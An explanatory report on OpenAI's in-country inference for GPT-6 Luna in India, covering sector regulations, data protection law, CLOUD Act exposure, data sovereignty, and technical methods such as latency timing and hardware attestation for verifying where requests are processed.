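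A bank might have a sensible reason for a blanket ban on foreign AI. A bank with 20,000 employees cannot easily check which of them is about to paste a borrower's file into a prompt, so a blanket ban is simpler to enforce than a rule about content. Processing requests in India lets such a bank relax the ban without teaching every employee which data may leave the country. This is a practical benefit that does not depend on the law.

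When the same bank sends the loan application from the earlier examples, the service is probably material, because a leak would harm the borrower. The exceptions for software bought by subscription and for off-the-shelf products with little customisation seem unlikely to apply to an API that the bank has built into its lending system, and the RBI separately lists cloud computing among the services it covers. The bank should therefore assume that the full chapter applies. It could still use a model abroad on the conditions above, but if it made the loan digitally, it would also have to meet the deletion deadline.

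Foreign banks with branches in India have more flexibility because they can depart from a provision on IT outsourcing if the RBI accepts their explanation.

### Securities firms and insurers

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates stockbrokers, mutual funds and exchanges. Its framework for cloud services, issued in March 2023, comes closest to what Business Standard attributed to the RBI. It requires firms to store and process their cloud data, including logs, within India's legal borders. For investors from abroad, firms must keep the original data accessible in India. SEBI said it did not want cloud services to weaken its access to data or its powers of search and seizure, which is much the same reason the RBI gave for its payments rule.

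The argument behind the launch therefore holds for a stockbroker in Mumbai who wants a model to summarise client orders. The prompt would contain data that must stay in India, so processing it in Virginia for two seconds would break the rule, even if everything were deleted afterwards.

This broker needs local inference, but that may not be enough. SEBI also requires the cloud provider to be approved by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, and the data centre to have passed a government-recognised audit. The broker would have to get the names of the data centre and its operator from OpenAI before signing. Logs could also be a problem, because OpenAI's usage records may leave India.

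In August 2024, SEBI added a broader localisation requirement to its cybersecurity framework, but it suspended the requirement that December. SEBI revises its circulars often, so a broker should work from the current text.

In 2015, the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India issued regulations requiring insurers to hold records of all policies issued and claims made in India, including electronic records, in data centres in India. The regulations that replaced them in 2025 kept that requirement.

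Suppose a health insurer in Chennai wants a one-page summary of a 30-page hospital file for the person deciding a claim. The file is part of the claim record, so the insurer must hold it in India. If the insurer keeps the original in India and sends a copy of the text to a model abroad, which keeps nothing, the insurer has arguably complied.

It is less certain that insurers may process data abroad than that digital lenders may. The RBI explicitly allows lenders to do so and sets a deadline for deletion. The insurance records rule doesn't address foreign processing, so insurers have to infer that it is permitted. Hospital files are also among the most sensitive kinds of personal data. Foreign inference was probably allowed as long as the records stayed in India, but many insurers would have avoided it anyway. Local inference removes the doubt about location.

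### The data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act applies to almost any company that handles digital personal data. Under the Act, a company that decides why and how to process the data is a data fiduciary. A supplier that processes the data on that company's behalf, as OpenAI would for an API customer, is a data processor.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act has no general requirement to keep data in India. Companies can send personal data abroad unless the central government restricts transfers to a particular country, and it had named none when it published the accompanying Rules in November 2025. Under the Rules, the government can also set conditions on making the data available to foreign states or bodies they control. Stricter rules for particular sectors take precedence over the Act, so a payments firm must still follow the Reserve Bank of India's data storage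 rules.

The Rules could stop large companies from transferring some personal data out of India. The government can designate a company as a "significant data fiduciary" based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of its data. On the advice of a committee, it can then specify personal data that these companies must keep in India, along with traffic data about the flow of that personal data.

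If the government used this power on data such as health records, a designated company could no longer send them to a model abroad, even for a moment. OpenAI's service in India would become one of the few ways to use OpenAI's models on those records. Traffic data might still be a problem, because it is unclear under the Rules whether it includes OpenAI's usage records, such as a log entry showing that an account sent 6,000 tokens at 11:42.

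These provisions are not yet in force. The government introduced the law in stages, and eWeek, citing the law firm Fisher Phillips, gives 13 May 2027 as the date for full compliance. OpenAI launched its service six months before that date. Until the provisions take effect, 2011 rules under the Information Technology Act govern sensitive personal data such as passwords, financial details and health information. A company can send this data abroad if the recipient protects it to the same standard and either the person concerned has consented or the transfer is necessary for a contract with them.

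Suppose an online clothing shop in Surat wants a model to draft replies to complaints about late deliveries. The prompts contain names, addresses and order histories. No sectoral regulator tells the shop where to process this data, and most of it is not sensitive data under the 2011 rules. The shop should have no card numbers to send, because the RBI's card directions keep the restriction on merchants storing them, as Mint reported.

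This shop could use a model abroad before the launch and still can. After May 2027 it can continue to do so unless the government restricts transfers to the country where the model runs. It would choose an Indian project only to satisfy customers who care where their data is processed, or to protect itself against a future restriction. That protection matters more to a retailer with 200 million customers, which the government might designate, than to a shop in Surat.

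### The five cases compared

| Company and task | Rule on location | Inference abroad before the launch | What local inference changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments firm sorting disputes | Store payment data only in India | Allowed on conditions, with some doubt about AI: delete within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier | Removes the deadline and the doubt |
| Digital lender reading bank statements | Store all data only in India | Allowed on conditions: delete and bring back within 24 hours | Removes the deadline and makes certification easier |
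| Bank shortening its travel policy | None that applies | Merely avoided | Nothing in law, but the bank can relax a blanket ban |
| Insurer summarising a hospital file | Hold policy and claim records in India | Probably allowed on condition that the records stay in India | Removes the doubt about location |
| Retailer answering complaints | Possible limits on transfers abroad | Allowed, and avoided only by choice | Little now, more if the government restricts transfers |

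None of these five companies faced a clear ban. OpenAI's Nitin Bawankule called the obstacle a "practical barrier", which is more accurate for most customers than Business Standard's description of it as a legal one.

A compliance officer can still stop a project. An officer who approves foreign inference has to explain to auditors why an FAQ from 2019 covers a language model, and show that a company in California deleted data on time. Many officers would refuse, which seems reasonable, because the firm could lose the right to take on new customers if the approval is wrong, and would lose a convenient summary if they refuse. The launch changes this tradeoff only for requests that OpenAI will process in India.

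### Duties that apply wherever the model runs

Keeping a request in India does not change most of a company's legal duties. Discussing Amazon's similar service in September, eWeek warned that local inference does not automatically make a use of AI compliant. Businesses still have to look at how they collect, store, log and govern the data.

The Reserve Bank of India requires non-bank digital lenders to get a borrower's explicit consent before sharing personal information with any third party, even one with servers in India, unless a law or regulator requires the sharing. The lender in Jaipur should ask applicants before it sends their bank statements to OpenAI, and it needs another way to assess those who refuse. Borrowers can later withdraw consent and ask the lender to delete their data. The data protection Act will require the shop in Surat to have consent or another recognised ground.

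The Act makes a company responsible for protecting personal data even when a processor handles it, with penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees for failing to take reasonable precautions. In July 2026 the RBI also issued separate cybersecurity directions for banks, non-bank lenders and several other types of institution, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cybersecurity, Technology Risk, Resilience and Assurance Framework, July 31, 2026* (2026). The November direction added annual system audits for payments firms, according to Business Standard's *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment system operators* (2026).

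The RBI expects a bank that runs software in the cloud to use an architecture that keeps encryption keys under the bank's control. This is hard to reconcile with an AI service, because OpenAI has to decrypt a loan application to process it, whichever country the model runs in. The bank could argue that the requirement covers only data it stores in the cloud, of which there is almost none under zero data retention (ZDR). It should settle this with its auditors beforehand.

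**Incidents and logs.** A bank has to report a cyber incident to the RBI within six hours of its supplier detecting it. That period can start before the bank knows about the incident, so the contract has to oblige OpenAI to notify the bank at once. Non-bank payment operators also have six hours to report cyberattacks, and they must preserve audit logs for at least five years, according to NDTV Profit. With zero data retention (ZDR), a payments firm has to keep any log of its prompts itself.

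The bank must secure the right to audit its supplier, and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) must be able to inspect both the supplier and its subcontractors. The RBI asks for "unrestricted and effective access" to the relevant data and premises, subject to security protocols. Its inspectors can reach a data centre in India more easily than one abroad, but they still need an address and a contractual right to enter, and OpenAI's announcement provides neither.

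The bank has to approve the subcontractors its supplier uses, keep an inventory of the important companies in the supply chain, and make the supplier liable for their performance. If the supplier is OpenAI, the bank has to look into whoever operates the chips in India and the network company that handles incoming traffic. The bank also needs an exit plan in case OpenAI withdraws the service or the bank wants to leave, and the plan should name an alternative.

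More detailed expectations may follow. In July 2026 the RBI published draft guidance on how institutions should manage data, including data in third-party arrangements. The Data Security Council of India's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Expectations for Data Governance* summarises the draft.

On 3 December 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, the RBI issued its final guidance on the risks of models, including AI models from outside suppliers. The guidance covers whether a model works and who is responsible for it. Neither of the two press reports on the guidance mentions a requirement about where a model runs.

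A bank cannot examine GPT-6 Luna's design or training data, so the RBI allows other checks. *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) lists them: testing outputs against preset benchmarks, comparing them with past results, and checking that they are stable. The bank in Pune could run Luna on 500 old loan applications whose important facts its staff have already recorded, count the omissions and errors, and send some of the applications through twice to see how much the summaries vary. For AI that generates content, the RBI also expects human oversight and verification of outputs. A credit officer who approves loans from the summaries alone, without opening the applications, would provide little oversight or verification.

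The final text is less strict than the June 2026 draft, which had envisaged a "kill switch" for shutting down a model. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, the RBI describes the framework as guidance to be applied in proportion to a model's risk, and sets no adoption date. It dropped a proposal to make institutions keep records for ten years. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may use a model before validating it, with suitable controls and approvals.

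The RBI still holds a bank accountable for the outcome if a supplier discloses too little about its model. The bank must identify and reduce the resulting risks. If Luna leaves a second mortgage out of a summary and the bank lends too much as a result, the bank cannot shift responsibility to OpenAI, regardless of the country where the model ran.

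## Whether data processed in India is under Indian control

A loan application can stay in India from the bank's server to the model and back, but people in other countries may still have power over it. An American judge can order OpenAI to produce data, and OpenAI can close the bank's account. How much this matters depends on what data OpenAI has kept and how much the bank relies on the service.

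Data sovereignty is the power of a state or organisation to decide who may use, obtain or withhold its data and the services that depend on it. Companies often use the term more narrowly. When OpenAI began storing data in India in 2025, it said this would help customers meet "local data sovereignty requirements", although it offered only a choice of where to keep saved content. *Sovereign AI* (2025) distinguishes sovereignty from data localisation, because sovereignty also requires legal authority over the data and control of the technology that stores and processes it.

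The Indian government is working on its own definition of a sovereign cloud. In August 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up a committee to frame a policy on sovereign clouds, according to Mint's *What makes a cloud sovereign?* Mint says that having servers in India is not enough to make a cloud sovereign, and that a country may also need control over the software that manages the cloud, the people who administer it and the encryption keys.

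For a request to GPT-6 Luna in India, the parts of control fall to different parties:

| Part of control | Who or what has it |
| --- | --- |
| Location of the computation | India |
| Legal jurisdiction | India, over the machines and the bank; the United States, over OpenAI |
| Ownership of the machines | Not public; Microsoft was OpenAI's only listed cloud supplier in India in July |
| Control of the model | OpenAI, which decides who may use it and when to change or retire it |

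*Beyond Training* (2026) cites a similar division by territory, the provider's nationality and the chip maker's nationality. By these criteria, GPT-6 Luna runs on Indian territory for an American provider, on chips most likely designed by an American company.

OpenAI's head of enterprise in India told Business Standard that local inference gives companies "more control over where supported workloads run". This is true, but it concerns only location. People who think local processing brings broader control would argue roughly that Indian law governs the machines because they are in India, so a foreign government cannot get at the data. They would add that the data belongs to the customer, who can keep it locked, and that nobody abroad can take away a service that runs in India.

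### Indian courts and regulators

Indian law governs machines in India. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that a state can exercise jurisdiction over conduct on its territory. An Indian judge can order the operator of a data centre in Mumbai to preserve a disk or admit an inspector, and can enforce the order against people and property in India. If the disk is in Virginia, Indian investigators may have to ask the US government for help under a treaty, which can take many months.

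One objection is that Indian courts didn't need local servers to reach OpenAI, because in August 2025 the company had already set up an Indian legal entity that they could summon (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI sets up India unit, begins local hiring*). Jurisdiction also doesn't guarantee control, since, as *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* points out, a government with a legal claim over a data centre does not necessarily control the equipment or the data. For example, a Delhi court might order OpenAI to produce a file that only engineers in California can retrieve.

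Processing data in India adds somewhat to the control that authorities have through the Indian entity, because it puts equipment within reach of a court order and gives a regulator such as SEBI, which wants to keep its powers of search and seizure, a place to search. Under zero data retention (ZDR), though, an inspector would find very little there. An Indian regulator is more likely to want the bank's own records.

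Processing data in India also avoids exposing it to a third country. If OpenAI processed the loan application in the Emirates, the authorities there could claim jurisdiction over the machines, and American courts could still make demands of OpenAI. The text would cross more foreign networks, and a computer abroad would have to decrypt it, which might let local staff or an intruder read it. *From data localisation to AI localisation* (Shivam, 2026) describes in-country inference as removing a point at which sensitive data can cross a border, and as "one layer of sovereignty, not the whole stack". Some customers cannot do without that layer. Naresh Singh, a Gartner analyst, said in Computer Weekly's *OpenAI targets India with datacentre push* that without a data centre in India, OpenAI would find the coming sovereignty requirements "difficult, if not impossible" to meet.

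### How the CLOUD Act reaches data abroad

The U.S. government may be able to obtain data held in India under an American law of March 2018, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. The act amended the rules on stored communications to require a provider to preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is inside or outside the United States, according to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The rule covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which very likely includes OpenAI's API.

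Storing data abroad was briefly a defence against US demands for it. In July 2016 a US appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to hand over data from a server in Ireland in a drugs case. Congress passed the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court could decide the appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice's white paper on the Act, *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), argues that Congress only restored the usual reading of the law. It adds that the more than 60 countries in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime must give their own authorities a similar power to demand data stored abroad.

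The definition of "control" is important for an Indian customer. The department's white paper takes its definition from the Convention's explanatory report, which says a company controls data abroad if it can freely produce that data from inside the country requesting it. By this definition, OpenAI controls a loan file stored on a disk in India if its staff in San Francisco can retrieve it. This would be true even if the Tata Group, with which OpenAI has agreed to develop data centres, owned the building and every rack in it.

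The bank's ownership of the file doesn't help either. OpenAI tells API customers that their data remains "entirely owned by you", but the department says ownership does not decide what a provider has to disclose. The situation might be more complicated if an Indian subsidiary held the data, because an American court would then have to examine whether the parent company had enough control over it. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) says that "possession, custody, or control" has no clear definition.

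Suppose American prosecutors suspect the food wholesaler of laundering money through an importer in New Jersey and want its loan application. They would normally need a search warrant to get the text itself. A judge has to find probable cause, from sworn evidence, that someone committed a specific crime and that the data contains evidence of it. The warrant must also describe what the prosecutors are looking for, so they couldn't ask for all of the bank's prompts in case they found something.

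The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* also lets investigators get some content without showing probable cause. They can use a subpoena, or a court order with a lower standard, if they notify the customer first, though they can sometimes delay the notice. They need only a subpoena to get the account holder's name, session times and means of payment, and they don't have to tell the customer. Much of that is system data, which OpenAI may keep outside India anyway.

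Justice Department guidance advises prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself before asking its provider, if this is practical and would not compromise the investigation. If the business is a bank in Pune, this may mean a slow request through the Indian government, so prosecutors could see OpenAI as the faster route.

The CLOUD Act gives a provider such as OpenAI 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change a demand that would make it break another country's law. The customer must be neither a US person nor a US resident, and the other country must have an agreement with the United States under the Act. The bank meets the first condition. *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States has concluded agreements only with the United Kingdom and Australia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act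 Resources* lists no agreement or negotiation with India.

OpenAI could still rely on comity, the older principle that courts should respect other countries' laws, because Congress expressly left it in place. A judge would weigh American and Indian interests, as the department expects courts to do. The argument would be much stronger if an Indian rule forbade the disclosure. Once the relevant provisions take effect, India's data protection rules will let the government set conditions on giving personal data to foreign states, which could create such a conflict.

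In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, testified under oath to the French Senate that the company could not guarantee that data in European data centres would be kept from the US government, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. His testimony concerned the US government's legal power to obtain data and does not show how often it uses that power. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) describes SecNumCloud, a French qualification for cloud services that aims to protect sensitive data both from criminals and from foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders.

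### Data that OpenAI never saved

If the bank sends the loan application under zero data retention (ZDR) and prosecutors arrive with a warrant a week later, OpenAI will no longer have the application or the summary to hand over. ZDR therefore protects data from CLOUD Act demands much better than an Indian server does, and events in 2025 partly tested that protection.

The New York Times had sued OpenAI for using its articles to train models. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and API customers without ZDR. For those API customers, OpenAI now had to keep logs indefinitely instead of for the normal 30 days.

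OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order did not affect users of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, or API customers on endpoints with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI said the ZDR customers were exempt because there was no stored data for the order to affect.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The exception did not cover India. If the clothing shop in Surat used the API on default settings that summer, some of its replies to customers may have stayed in OpenAI's restricted storage long after the shop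 expected them to be deleted.

OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving output from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the requests came from. The list includes deccanherald.com and several domains ending in ".in". In October 2025 OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data, and that the company was not giving the data to the newspaper or the court at that time. The lawsuit was still running in autumn 2026.

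A civil suit about newspaper articles was enough to suspend OpenAI's deletion policy for businesses around the world, although no prosecutor was involved and nobody suspected the customers of anything. Business customers were exempt only because of their product or retention setting. OpenAI lists no exemption based on the country where data is stored.

The episode is limited evidence that ZDR protects data. The court dealt with logs that OpenAI was already making. An order to start recording prompts that OpenAI normally discards would be far more intrusive and harder to justify, but the exemption does not prove that a court would refuse to issue one. Separate US laws on live interception and foreign intelligence also do not depend on a saved copy.

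Even under ZDR, OpenAI would still have the 2,000 old loan files that the bank uploaded earlier, and a warrant could cover them. Investigators can require a provider to preserve what it holds for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a court order. If the bank deleted its files after such a request, OpenAI would have to keep its copies. The prompt cache, which ZDR also leaves in place, is harder to obtain because it expires within 24 hours. Investigators would need to know about the loan application almost as soon as the bank sent it.

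### Encryption keys that the customer holds

A bank that has to leave files with OpenAI can use Enterprise Key Management, with which OpenAI encrypts saved application state using keys from the bank's own key system. If the bank withdraws the key, the 2,000 loan files become unreadable, and OpenAI could give an investigator only encrypted data. The CLOUD Act does not create a new power to make providers decrypt data.

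But the bank has to withdraw the key in time. During normal service, OpenAI's systems can use the key to open the files, because the model could not search them otherwise. A judge can forbid OpenAI from telling the bank about a warrant, generally for up to a year under Justice Department policy. The bank would then have no reason to withdraw the key unless it noticed something unusual in its own record of when the key was used.

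OpenAI supports key systems run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a customer that uses a different one has to copy its keys into one of these. All three companies are American, so an Indian bank using its own keys to guard against OpenAI would still depend on another American company.

Customer-held encryption keys do not protect the text of a request while GPT-6 Luna is processing it, because the model can only process unencrypted text. During those few seconds, whoever controls the machine could read the text. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that runs a model on its own hardware, where the hospital's administrators may still be able to read the records.

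ZDR and customer-held keys therefore protect against much the same thing, a later demand for saved data. A bank that already has ZDR needs keys mainly for the features that still save content.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A foreign government or company can also hurt an Indian customer by cutting off the service, without reading any of the customer's data. This happened to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft.

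On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions that covered Nayara's refinery at Vadinar, in Gujarat. Microsoft then suspended the company's email, Teams and cloud access. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft was restricting access to "its own data" despite fully paid licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Nayara used the Indian company Rediff for email in the meantime, but Rediff could not recover the messages and files that Microsoft held, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*.

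The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft had restored the services by the hearing on 30 July. *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* (Thyagarajan) reports that the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition and return to court if the problem recurred. The court did not rule on whether the suspension was lawful.

An American company thus cut off an Indian one because of European sanctions that India had not adopted. An Indian data centre would not have helped if Microsoft had disabled the accounts on it. The case is also weak evidence that Indian courts can help, since Microsoft's Indian subsidiary had to answer within two days and the service came back. But Microsoft was also talking to the European Union about keeping Nayara connected, so it is unclear whether the lawsuit was the reason.

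Indian ownership of the data centre might not have helped either. The Indian Express opinion article *For India to realise vision of being global AI infra hub* warns that even a minority foreign stake can expose an Indian data centre to sanctions. It cites a second dispute, in which the refiner Nayara went to the same court after the German software company SAP withdrew its services.

Most Indian banks have no Russian shareholder under sanctions, so few of them are likely to be cut off as Nayara was. A bank that lost access to GPT-6 Luna under ZDR would also lose less than Nayara did, because its loan files would still be on its own servers and only the tool that summarises them would be gone. This would be a nuisance if the bank still had enough clerks to read the applications, but a serious problem if it had halved their number after adopting the tool.

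*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run and manage a system. A Delhi judge could order OpenAI to restore the bank's account. If OpenAI refused, or American law forbade it to comply, the judge could fine its Indian company but could not make GPT-6 Luna answer requests. The service may also depend on systems outside India, such as those that check the customer's key or deliver software updates.

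### The US government and access to models

In June 2026 the US government influenced who could use OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans for the GPT-5.6 family and, at the government's request, began with a small group of trusted partners whose identities it shared with the government. The restriction covered the whole family, including Luna, a small, cheap model. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it keeps tools from users and "global partners who need them".

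The request concerned a first release and did not single out India. American companies outside the small group also had to wait, and nobody lost a model they were already using. The delay was also temporary, and by August Indian companies could run GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in India through Amazon. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the United States would shut off a service in India. It does show that OpenAI will delay a model when the US government asks, and a data centre in Mumbai cannot run a model that OpenAI has not released there.

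An order to a competitor that month is more worrying. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals worldwide, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mint's opinion column *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*. The department cited a security concern about a way around the models' safeguards, and later lifted the order. People lost models they were using, and because the order was based on nationality, it would have covered Indian users whether the models ran in Mumbai or Oregon.

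The government might never see a reason to treat GPT-6 Luna this way, since it is a small model for routine work, but in the same month OpenAI held back a Luna model along with the more capable models in its family. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* links the June restrictions to the Nayara case. The comparison is fair with respect to access, because in both cases a decision made outside India determined whether Indian customers could use a service.

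This affects the exit plan that the Reserve Bank of India expects from banks. A bank that names Claude as its substitute for GPT-6 Luna is protected against an OpenAI outage or price increase, but not against action by the US government, which restricted models from both companies within two weeks. To protect against that, the bank would need a substitute that no American company can switch off, such as an open-weight model on its own machines.

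## How a customer or regulator could check where a request was processed

The bank in Pune sees its request leave and the summary come back. If an overloaded Indian site sent some requests to Singapore, the summaries would look the same, so neither the bank nor its customers would notice.

An auditor who asks whether a loan application "stayed in India" is asking whether the request entered India, whether the model ran there, and whether any copy left the country.

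To show that the request entered India, the bank needs evidence about the first computer that received it. The bank also needs evidence about the machine that did the inference, and something that ties that machine to this request, to show that the model ran there.

The claim that no copy left India is much harder to support. Someone would have to account for every outgoing connection from every machine that held the readable text, and only OpenAI and its suppliers can see those connections. Some traffic will leave the country anyway, because OpenAI's commitment does not cover system data. An inspector who sees encrypted traffic going to California cannot easily tell whether it contains a token count or the loan application.

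### Web addresses and IP locations

The country prefix in an address such as in.api.openai.com doesn't imply that the model runs in that country, because OpenAI can direct requests sent to that address anywhere. OpenAI has similar addresses for Canada, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but in its November documentation it promised only local storage for those countries, not local processing.

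The bank could look up the IP address behind the name in a database that estimates locations. That address probably belongs to Cloudflare, which receives requests on OpenAI's behalf. Networks like Cloudflare's often use one IP address in many cities at once, so the database might name the wrong city.

Timing a short test message, or ping, works better. If a server in Mumbai gets a reply within 2 milliseconds (ms), the equipment that replied is at most about 200 km away, so the request is received in India. But that equipment only receives requests and passes them on, over a network the bank cannot see, to a model that could be in Hyderabad or Virginia.

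The bank could also run a traceroute, which lists the routers along a path, but the trace would normally stop at the same equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats traceroutes and internet name records as supporting evidence that is insufficient by itself.

### Timing the model's reply

The bank can learn more by timing an answer that only the model could have written. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the request has to reach the model before the reply can come back. Northern Virginia is about 12,850 km from Mumbai by the shortest path over the Earth's surface, so the 25,700 km round trip takes at least about 129 ms.

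The last column of this table uses 300 ms as an illustrative time for the model to read the prompt and produce its first token.

| Where the model runs | Distance from Mumbai | Shortest round trip | Earliest reply with 300 ms of computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyderabad | 620 km | 6.2 ms | 306 ms |
| Singapore | 3,900 km | 39 ms | 339 ms |
| Northern Virginia | 12,850 km | 129 ms | 429 ms |

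Suppose the bank rents a small server in Mumbai, opens a connection in advance, and asks GPT-6 Luna a question containing a random number, so that nobody could have prepared the answer. If the first token arrives after 100 ms, the signal could have travelled at most 10,000 km each way. That rules out Virginia, which is farther away, but the model could still have been in Singapore or Europe. To rule out Singapore, the bank would need a reply in less than 39 ms.

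Even a very fast reply may not show which country the model is in, because Karachi is closer to Mumbai than Delhi is. Timing replies to test servers in several Indian cities would narrow down the location.

A slow reply doesn't show where a request was processed. If the answer takes 500 ms, the model might be in Virginia, or it might be in Mumbai with other customers' requests ahead in the queue. Real round trips also take longer than the minimum for the distance, because cables follow indirect routes and routers add delays.

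The model's computing time is the main practical problem. If computing takes 300 ms, even a model next door to the bank's server would reply too late to rule out Virginia. A reply after 350 ms would rule out Virginia only if the bank knew that Luna's computing always takes more than 221 ms, and OpenAI could shorten that time with faster chips. Asking for a longer answer doesn't help, because a distant machine streams its tokens without waiting for the bank, so the distance delays the whole stream only once.

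The bank can improve its chances by using a very short prompt, asking for a one-word answer, repeating the test thousands of times and looking at the fastest replies. It could also send the same prompts to OpenAI's American address from a separate project. If the Indian address were consistently faster by more than 129 ms, that would suggest the model is running nearby, although a shorter queue or different chips could also explain the difference.

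A provider could cheat by having a small model in Mumbai write the first word while Luna worked abroad. It could also use radio or satellite laser links, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second and would cut the minimum round-trip time to Virginia to about 86 ms. The bank has little reason to expect OpenAI to do either. More fundamentally, the bank can't use timing to detect whether its data was copied, because a machine in Mumbai can send the loan application to Virginia without delaying its reply to the bank.

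### What hardware attestation proves

Confidential computing protects data while a machine is processing it. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory so that the operator's other software cannot read it. Through remote attestation, a customer can check what is running inside:

1. The customer sends the machine a new random number.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short code that changes if the software changes.
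3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a key that the customer can trace to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software that it, or an auditor it trusts, has examined.

A valid report shows that a genuine chip has loaded that exact software, and the random number shows that the report is new. If the customer then encrypts the loan application so that only the attested software can read it, the report also identifies the software that handles the application. An auditor can examine whether that software can send prompts elsewhere, so attestation is useful evidence that no copy was sent out, provided it covers every program that reads the text, including the safety checks.

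Attestation reports from Intel and AMD processors contain no evidence of where the machine is, so a chip can produce an equally valid report in Mumbai or Virginia (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025). Not knowing the machine's location is also a security problem, because someone with physical access to it may be able to forge its reports. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts the signing keys by intercepting signals between the processor and its memory, using equipment that costs less than $1,000.

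Rezabek and colleagues propose linking the processor's report to a second one, signed by a security chip that the cloud company has certified. Together, the reports show that the software is running on a machine in that company's data centres. They built the system on Google's cloud with Intel processors. A similar system could show the Pune bank that its request ran in, say, a Microsoft data centre. It would show that the data centre was in India only if Microsoft's certificate identified the site, and the bank would have to trust Microsoft to identify it correctly.

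An outside body could certify the site instead. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) mentions combining certification with sensors that detect physical intrusion, and gives Apple as an example. *Attestable Audit* favours a neutral cloud company as host, partly because such companies often keep their data centres' locations secret. This makes physical attacks harder, but an Indian regulator would need the address to inspect the site.

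In its residency documentation and release note, OpenAI does not offer attestation reports for GPT-6 Luna in India. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, describes the use of attestation and related privacy technology for AI safety as "an open area of exploration" in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Meta's AI service for WhatsApp does generate attestation reports, and the white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes how they are generated and verified.

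### Research on locating AI chips

Much of the research on locating AI chips concerns American export controls, because the US government wants to know whether smugglers have moved restricted chips to countries such as China. The usual proposal combines attestation with timing. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge and times how long the chip takes to sign it and send it back. Signing takes far less computation than running a language model, so the response time reflects the distance more closely.

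*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a basic form of location verification has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own version. It puts the cost at less than $1 million for the chips' built-in software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), such measurements can typically identify only the country, though a landmark close to the chip can make them much more precise. Country-level precision would be enough for most Indian customers.

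An operator can undermine the method by adding delay to hide where a chip is, or by taking over a landmark and falsifying its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that private high-speed cables could make a chip seem closer than it is. This can cause errors in a system that estimates distance from normal internet speeds, but the maximum distance calculated from the speed of light still holds.

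In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested a method that does not need the manufacturer's keys. They fingerprinted each chip by running their own code on rented GPUs and measuring small differences in how long each part of the chip took to reach memory. They then measured round-trip times from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices.

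For one GPU, 169 of these devices responded. Alpay and Alpay discarded one because its registered location was physically impossible given its timing. Timings from the rest placed the GPU within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The closest device had a round trip of 0.79 ms, so the GPU was at most 79 km away from it. The results were less precise with fewer devices nearby. Another test placed a GPU within 270 km of its declared site, and a third, with fewer measuring points, could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik.

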